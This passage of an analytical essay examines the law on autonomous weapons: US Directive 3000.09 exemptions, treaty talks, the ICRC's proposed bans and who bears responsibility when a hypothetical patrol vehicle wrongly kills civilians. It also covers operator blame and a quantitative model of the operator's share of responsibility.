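| Fire at drones by itself, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Fire at drones by itself, with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes |
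| Fire at people by itself, with or without an operator | Autonomous | Yes |
| Switch between waiting for approval and firing at people by itself | Both | Yes |

The last row applies to any vehicle that patrols with the operator off the loop and hands control to him at contact. Waiting for his approval during contact A does not make the vehicle semi-autonomous, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon with an autonomous mode.

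The second row is based on an exemption that closely fits the depot vehicle. It covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" to defend deployed vehicles, including autonomous ones. Materiel is military equipment, and the Pentagon's dictionary excludes buildings. The drone in contact B qualifies, but the man in contact A, the rifleman and the farmhouse do not. A truck full of soldiers also qualifies, because the exemption doesn't require the equipment to be empty. A legal reviewer should therefore find out whether the software can distinguish crewed vehicles from uncrewed ones.

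The condition about supervision is harder to meet. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A manufacturer could argue that a stop button is enough, because the definition concerns only design. But the earlier time budget showed that an operator who is on the phone when the drone appears will probably press the button too late. If the definition requires an operator who can actually step in in time, the commander can avoid senior review only by having somebody watch the vehicle all night, which saves no staff.

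Another exemption covers the static defence of installations with people in them against urgent or massed attacks. It might apply if the drone flew past the vehicle towards the sleeping soldiers, though lawyers could dispute whether a mobile gun counts as a static defence. This exemption also requires supervision and does not cover firing at people.

A commander cannot widen these permissions himself. If the army approved the vehicle as a supervised anti-drone gun, he may not let it fire at people, even if he expects an attack that night. The army also needs a new senior review if a weapon's software, targets or surroundings change substantially from what the officials approved. A vehicle approved for a fenced desert base would probably need another review before it patrolled past a village.

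The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Legislation reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the secretary of defense to give notice of such waivers.

Outsiders know little about how strict the reviewers are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the seven years since the first directive. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had done so since.

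The evidence on the Pentagon's looser guidelines for AI is better, but it isn't encouraging. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are only a memo, whereas the directive requires a monitoring regime before a system is fielded. But monitoring needs staff, and the division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

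### The revision that has not appeared

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV carried their account. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

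A person who monitors actions that the AI starts is on the loop at best, so the operator in contact A could at most veto them. But the chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If that is accurate, current practice is more cautious than the directive, which permits weapons that select their own targets.

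On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption of military AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. It also requires the new directive to respect the chain of command. All AI that the security agencies adopt must be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor the system and take corrective action as needed. An unsupervised vehicle whose radio link is jammed hardly meets that definition. The Pentagon could apply the requirement while such a vehicle is on patrol, or it could decide that being able to correct the vehicle after it returns is enough.

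The deadline was 3 September, but no new directive appears to have become public by early December 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants the new command to start operating by October 2027, but did not mention an updated directive. The department may have finished the directive and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Commanders and reviewers without access to any newer text still have to work from the 2023 version.

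Proposals for the new text differ mainly on its scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would matter if a computer in the depot chose the targets and the vehicle only aimed and fired. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill became law, the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by rewriting its own directive, but the phrase would remain as vague as it is now.

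### Judgement before activation

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, identifies a different gap in the directive, which covers the development of autonomous weapons at length but gives little guidance on when a commander should use one. He thinks the Pentagon should stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activation and define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement, starting with planning. Like Baker, he holds that people are always in control of these weapons.

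Deveraux proposes four "pillars". The military would train and certify the people who plan for autonomous weapons. It would settle who may authorise their use, preferably at a level no higher than necessary. It would limit the weapons to certain types of target and situation, with a checklist for each mission, and it would investigate and report mistakes. He argues that when a certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, the planning satisfies the requirement for human judgement before launch.

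The operator will probably be too late for contact B, so it makes sense for a trained officer to check the directions of fire before departure. A checklist could also require the commander to phone the village and ask who is sleeping at the farmhouse.

The argument is weaker for contact A. Deveraux compares autonomous weapons with other destructive munitions, whose planners usually know what they want to destroy. The depot staff can plan the route carefully and still know nothing about the man with the long object. Deveraux tests his framework on hunting critical targets, protecting against missiles and denying terrain, which is the traditional use of mines. A patrol is closest to terrain denial. Armies have long let mines kill without direct supervision, but the record of mines near villages gives little support for letting patrols do the same.

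### The British standard

British policy uses language closer to the campaigners'. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that requires "appropriate human oversight", and a wider 2022 policy of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". In the 2022 policy, the ministry also said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

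The British term "control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment", but the qualifier "context-appropriate" narrows the difference. A British commander could argue that setting strict limits before departure is appropriate human involvement for a gun that fires only at drones. That argument would be much harder to make for a vehicle that decides by itself whether to shoot a villager. An American commander with senior approval could at least cite a procedure that allows the use of such a vehicle.

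### The treaty talks

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts does the drafting, and by 2025 its working text had two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in accordance with IHL, and would keep the rest under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on matters such as targets, area and duration. That phrase combines the word Horowitz prefers with the one DiNapoli prefers. The combination probably made the phrase easier for both camps to accept, but it gives no guidance to anyone who has to apply it to a patrol. In September 2026 the group adopted a set of elements for an instrument.

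The parties met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on one.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formally negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomacy. Supporters of a treaty also argue that letting machines select and attack people without adequate human control is morally objectionable and leaves it unclear who is responsible.

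The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. In earlier rounds, American delegates argued that existing law already governs these weapons and that a ban might do harm, because more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russian delegates also considered existing law sufficient. In 2017 they objected that there were no working examples to discuss. That objection is weaker now that Russia and Ukraine both use drones with some ability to find their own targets.

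Existing law may not be enough, because lawyers still disagree about when an autonomous attack begins and whether a person must judge each one. Two armies could send the same vehicle down the same road under different rules, and both could claim to be obeying the law. A treaty could settle some of these disagreements. It could also set a rule too early, if machines later prove better than frightened soldiers at sparing civilians, and the United States is right to count that as a drawback.

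The convention works by consensus, so one opponent can block a binding text in 2028 as well. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. There are enough of them to do so, since the month before the conference 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. Such a treaty might make American or Russian patrols more embarrassing for those states, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

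### The bans the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and to restrict all others. A patrol vehicle allowed to fire at people it encounters would probably fall under both bans.

The second ban is simpler to apply. If the vehicle selects and shoots the man in contact A or the rifleman in contact C on its own, it has targeted a person, however accurate its classifier is. Neither an operator's veto nor ARI's proposed five-second minimum would change this. If the vehicle cannot shoot a particular person until an operator approves it, a human has made the choice and the ban should not apply. A mode for firing at people without that approval could still fall under the ban even if it is switched off, because the ICRC's position covers weapons designed for that use as well as weapons used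 that way.

Whether the depot vehicle is unpredictable is more debatable. In its 2021 position, the ICRC applied the term to weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The vehicle's effects depend on whom it meets as well as on its software. A manufacturer could argue that the vehicle is predictable because its software is fixed and testers know its error rates, but a commander who can predict only that it will wrongly shoot about 2% of harmless strangers cannot predict which villagers it will shoot.

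A vehicle that fires only at military drones could fall outside both bans but would still be subject to the ICRC's restrictions. These include limits on area, duration and scale, use only where no civilians are present, and supervision by a person who can intervene in time. The village would have to be out of the gun's range, and somebody would have to be watching when the drone appeared. The ICRC would permit an armed patrol for contact B, but not one that sets out unsupervised.

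## Who answers for a wrongful attack

Suppose the rifleman in contact C opens fire, and the vehicle shoots back and kills the family of four in the farmhouse. As in the earlier example, the commander had estimated 0.08 civilian deaths, below his limit of 0.1. He hadn't made the phone call that would have revealed that the family was back. The deaths alone don't prove that anyone broke the law. But the call would have been easy, and stopping a man who was only hitting armour plate had little military value, so assume the attack was unlawful.

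There are four possible accounts of the operator's role. The vehicle may never have called him, or it may have called and got no answer. He may have watched the shooting without stopping it. Or he may have overridden the vehicle while it was holding its fire and shot at the house.

### The state

The state is the easiest to hold responsible, because a claimant does not usually have to prove what any soldier was thinking. Under rules drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon is therefore the state's own act, even if the weapon malfunctioned. The commission's commentary extends the rule to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol makes each party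 to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and makes a party that violates the protocol liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

Some lawyers see a difficulty because the vehicle is not a person. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, observes that scholars have paid relatively little attention to the state. According to Gaeta, Boutin also argues that the link between an autonomous weapon's behaviour and any human conduct may be too weak for the ordinary rule. Gaeta rejects this argument, and it is hard to see how it could succeed at the depot, because an officer sent the vehicle out with a live gun. If it did succeed, a state could avoid responsibility by automating more.

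A claimant must also show that the attack broke a rule. Some lawyers think the rules on targeting implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta disagrees, at least for rules such as the ban on attacking civilians. The dispute matters most in contact A, where the vehicle might mistake a villager for a fighter. In contact C the target was a real rifleman, and proportionality already depends on what the attacker could expect, so the argument would be about the missing phone call. A state could also plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event, but Gaeta thinks a malfunction would rarely meet the strict conditions.

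The family's surviving relatives may still receive no compensation. The ICRC explains that the traditional rule gives individual victims no right to it. Their own state would have to claim it, which doesn't help them in a civil war where that state sent the vehicle. Human rights law increasingly requires payment directly to victims, but the relatives would need a court that can hear their case.

If an allied militia guards the depot with a borrowed vehicle, even the state's responsibility is uncertain. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state directed or enforced the violation, while the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal required only that the state had overall control of the group. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) favours the tribunal's test for AI weapons, because opaque software makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a specific violation.

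### What a prosecutor has to prove

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove both an act and a state of mind. The act is simpler. Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon for an attack performs the attack, even though software picks the target. By that reasoning, the commander attacked the farmhouse even if he was asleep at the time.

Proving his state of mind is much harder. Article 85 of the protocol makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if death or serious injury results. Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* normally requires "intent and knowledge", meaning that a person wants a result or knows it will occur in the ordinary course of events. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains that lawyers disagree over recklessness, which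 means foreseeing a risk and taking it without justification. The Yugoslavia tribunal seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians, but it is disputed whether the International Criminal Court should do the same.

Even the broader view might not lead to a conviction in the farmhouse case. The vehicle was shooting at a rifleman, so the natural charge is a disproportionate attack. Both treaties expressly require knowledge for that charge, and the Rome Statute also requires the harm to be "clearly" excessive. A commander who believed there was a 20% chance that the family was at home did not know that his vehicle would kill them. He would probably be acquitted, as would an artillery officer who had made the same estimate.

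The commander may still have done wrong. The law required him to take feasible precautions, but Bo and colleagues note that failing to take them is not in itself a war crime. A court could, however, treat the failure as evidence that he meant to hit civilians. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* adds that a commander can violate IHL without committing any crime in the Rome Statute. His own army can discipline him for that, and some national laws punish negligence. For most wrongful robot attacks, a military disciplinary board is more likely than a trial in The Hague.

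### A commander without a guilty subordinate

Command responsibility seems well suited to this case because it covers officers who never fired a shot. Article 87 of the protocol obliges commanders to prevent and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, a superior who knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have made him aware of it, can be punished if he did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* goes further and covers a commander who "should have known".

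But Article 28 applies to crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's control. A vehicle cannot commit a crime, because it has no intent or knowledge. If no operator was involved, there is no guilty subordinate, and the doctrine cannot apply. Article 86 has a milder form of the same problem, since it refers to a breach by a subordinate.

Miller, a US Army lawyer and author of *Command Responsibility*, thinks the doctrine of command responsibility is still useful. Miller compares a robot's first unforeseeable error to a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray. The error is probably not a violation, but the commander must have it investigated and try to prevent another. If he does neither and keeps using the weapon, he may be criminally liable, because the next failure is foreseeable. Akkus (2020), by contrast, finds the attempts to apply command responsibility to these weapons impracticable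 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*.

Miller's argument explains the commander's own guilt better than it explains guilt for somebody else's crime. An officer who knows that the vehicle shot at an inhabited house last week, and sends it out tonight with the same settings, is taking a risk he understands. It is harder to decide what counts as the same failure. If the vehicle shoots a man with a rake in March and a man with a crutch in April, the commander will say that he fixed the problem with rakes and that the second shooting was a new failure. Because a patrol can meet anything, he could use this defence many times.

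### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in 2004. As Gaeta summarises him, machines that learn from their surroundings will make mistakes that their makers and users cannot trace to their own actions. Society must then either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or do without the machines.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot predict what it will do, the commander cannot control it, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that much of the debate on regulating military AI still revolves around this gap in responsibility.

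The state remains legally responsible for a wrongful attack, so the gap concerns only individuals. This does not fully answer Sparrow, who wanted a person to be accountable for each death. A better reply is that a commander is responsible for releasing a weapon whose behaviour he cannot predict. We likewise blame the owner of a savage dog even though he did not choose whom it would bite. But a court can convict the commander on this basis only if the law punishes recklessness, and as the farmhouse case shows, it often does not. States could close much of the gap by making such recklessness a crime, without having to settle any question about machines.

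The farmhouse is also a poor example of Sparrow's problem. The vehicle followed its settings, and a named officer chose them. He is protected from conviction because he did not know the family had returned, but an officer directing a howitzer could have been just as ignorant. Sparrow's argument fits contact A better, if the software mistakes a rake for a rifle in a way no tester had seen.

### Four versions of the same attack

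The state answers for the attack in all four versions. The table shows what the others might answer for. Most entries are grounds for discipline or a civil claim, and few would support a war crimes charge.

| What happened | Commander | Operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle called nobody | Permitting fire at houses without checking who was in them | Normally nothing | A missing alert, if the design promised one |
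| It called and nobody answered | A fallback that allowed fire without an answer | Leaving his post or ignoring the alert | An alert that failed or was easy to miss |
| The operator watched and did not stop it | The same permission, and any crime by the operator that he should have prevented | Failing to act, if he understood and had time | A stop button that failed, or a screen that hid what he needed |
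| The operator overrode the machine and fired | Poor training or orders, and any crime by the operator that he should have prevented | The shot itself | Controls that misled him |

If the vehicle alerted nobody, responsibility falls mainly on the commander, because the operator's orders allowed him to be on an unrelated phone call. The operator would bear more of it if those orders had told him to watch the village stretch.

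When an operator doesn't answer a vehicle's call, his responsibility depends on the reason. He neglected his duty if he slept through the alarm, but not if he was dealing with another vehicle or the enemy had jammed his link. In those cases, investigators should ask who assigned him ten robots. Whatever the reason, the commander chose what the vehicle would do if no one answered, and could have had it hold its fire.

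The developer is hard to prosecute in any version. Gaeta points out that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, while programmers usually work in peacetime. She also reports Marta Bo's opposing argument that programmers keep some control over the weapon after its activation and could be guilty if they understood and foresaw the risk. An engineer who retunes the vehicle at the depot between patrols would struggle to claim to be remote from the war. Gaeta suggests another basis for liability, treating the duty to review new weapons as one that individuals also owe, though she says the idea still needs exploring.

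### The operator as crumple zone

The easiest person to blame is the operator who watched on a screen as the attack killed four people and did not press the stop button. But it is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing a war crime. Article 86 requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. According to Bo and colleagues, however, the drafters of the Rome Statute left out a general rule on omissions because they could not agree on one.

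The case against the operator is strong if he saw a woman carry a child indoors, understood that the vehicle was about to fire, and had time to press the button to stop it. If he joined after the third shot and saw only a dark house, he had a duty to suspend an unlawful attack but no practical way to recognise one. Automation bias makes his silence even weaker evidence that he agreed with the machine.

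The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure he could hardly control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) applies the term to people whom designers keep in the loop for unexpected events that they may be unable to handle. The US Navy followed this pattern when it initially blamed the crew for the *McCain* collision.

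Elish's argument is a good reason to ask what the operator could have done before asking what he did. It also gives some reason to be suspicious of a manufacturer who adds a supervisor late in the design and gives him two seconds to object. But it should not excuse every operator. Some are careless, and an army that never blamed any of them would have little reason to expect them to be attentive.

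### Punishing a wrong override

If the operator overrode the vehicle and fired at the house himself, he is the attacker, and a court would judge him on what he knew, as it would any gunner. If he committed a crime, the commander could also be liable, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate.

Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, would punish an operator for overriding the system only if the circumstances did not justify the override. Their rule also covers an operator who mistakenly stops a shot that would have saved a soldier. It is right to judge the decision by what the operator knew, since otherwise his guilt would depend on luck.

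Even so, the rule may discourage the intervention Jensen and Sharp want. An operator who thinks there is a 60% chance that the vehicle is about to shoot unlawfully ought to stop it. But if he stops it and is wrong, he faces an inquiry into whether his override was justified, whereas if he does nothing, the inquiry will probably be about the software. A cautious operator will therefore not intervene, even when he thinks the machine is probably wrong.

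An army can reduce this effect by applying the same standard to both choices, so that an operator has to justify letting a shot go ahead as well as stopping it. This works only if he had the time and information to choose. Otherwise, he becomes Elish's crumple zone. The army could also presume that an order to hold fire was justified unless there is evidence of bad faith or gross carelessness, but it should not extend that presumption to an order to fire. Wrongly firing is worse than wrongly holding fire when only the vehicle is at risk, as it was outside the farmhouse.

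### Measuring the operator's share

It would help to know how much influence an operator really had. Douer and Meyer propose a way to calculate it, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

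Let Y be the machine's classification of a contact and Z the final result, which is either firing or holding fire. In their simplified weapon, the operator's share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the gun will fire, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's conclusion is known. This remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. As a share of H(Z), it is 0 if the machine's conclusion determines whether the gun fires, and 1 if the conclusion gives no information about this.

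Suppose that in 200 training encounters the machine recommends firing 100 times and holding fire 100 times, and the operator overrules one recommendation of each kind. The gun then fires in half the encounters, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The operator has a 1% chance of overruling any given recommendation, so H(Z|Y) is about 0.08 bits. His share is therefore about 8%, although he formally made every decision.

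| Recommendations he overrules, in each hundred | His share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 25 | 81% |
| 50 | 100% |

As the last row shows, the share measures the operator's influence on the result but not the quality of his judgement. An operator who overrules the machine half the time gets the maximum share, even though he may be tossing a coin. One who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends gets 0, because its output still predicts the result perfectly.

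Douer and Meyer also calculated a perfectly rational operator's share of responsibility. His share fell below 20% if the machine was more than twice as good as he was at telling targets from other things, and was close to 0 if it was more than three times as good. It rose again, to between 40 and 50%, when he and the designers set very different thresholds for firing, for instance because he cared far more about avoiding civilians. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

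In the model, being in the loop and being on the loop can give the same share, but only because the model leaves out time and so cannot show what happens when an operator responds too late. Its most practical lesson for the depot comes from its assumption that the operator has information of his own. An operator who sees only the vehicle's video of a dark farmhouse can add little to the vehicle's assessment, but one who can telephone a neighbour may have information unavailable to the software.

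Courts should not use the formula to decide guilt. It gives an average over many encounters, so an operator with a share of 8% may still have made the one decision that killed the family. The formula is more useful before the patrol. If tests show that operators have almost no influence, a legal reviewer knows that the army is buying a system whose operators would take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent.

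### The records an investigation needs

The investigators have to reconstruct what the vehicle detected, what the commander knew and what the operator could have done. Autonomous weapons have an advantage here, because they can record more than a frightened soldier remembers. Akkus counts this digital footprint among their benefits. But the army has to decide before departure what to keep, and for the farmhouse it would need at least:

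- the raw video, sound and other sensor data, with the vehicle's classifications and estimates
- the software version, every setting, and the name of whoever last changed them
- the commander's authorisation, his reasons for the limit of 0.1, and what he had heard about the family, with the time he heard it
- the time of each alert, the state of the radio link, what the operator's screen showed, and each button he pressed
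- the other vehicles he was supervising, his hours on duty and his training
- the results of the legal review, and reports of earlier failures

The vehicle's clock has to agree with the one at the desk. If it is three seconds behind, the records may show a stop command arriving after a shot when it actually came before. The vehicle should also send back copies of the most important records when it can, in case a drone destroys it, and keep a protected copy on board in case the enemy jams the link. Records of the commander's reasons matter because an autonomous weapon may help a user hide his intent, as Bo and colleagues warn. A commander who wanted the family dead could loosen the limits, wait for somebody to shoot from the house, and call the result an error.

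A log can record that the software labelled a shape "rifle" with 97% confidence without recording why. Miller thinks weapons need software whose decisions people can understand, because otherwise investigators cannot establish the cause of an unforeseen act. Without that knowledge, he writes, commanders may have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. The software's explanation of its own decision may sound convincing and still be wrong, so investigators should test it. If the army has kept the sensor data and the exact version of the software, investigators can replay the encounter, remove one detail at a time and see when the decision changes.

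Somebody outside the army should be able to check the result. Article 90 of the protocol provides for an international fact-finding commission, which can set up a seven-member chamber to examine an alleged grave breach. The commission can act only if the states concerned accept its authority, and it publishes its findings only if all parties to the conflict ask it to. The villagers may therefore have to rely on an investigation by the army that sent the vehicle. That army should at least lodge a sealed copy of the records with someone outside the commander's unit before anyone at the depot can edit them.
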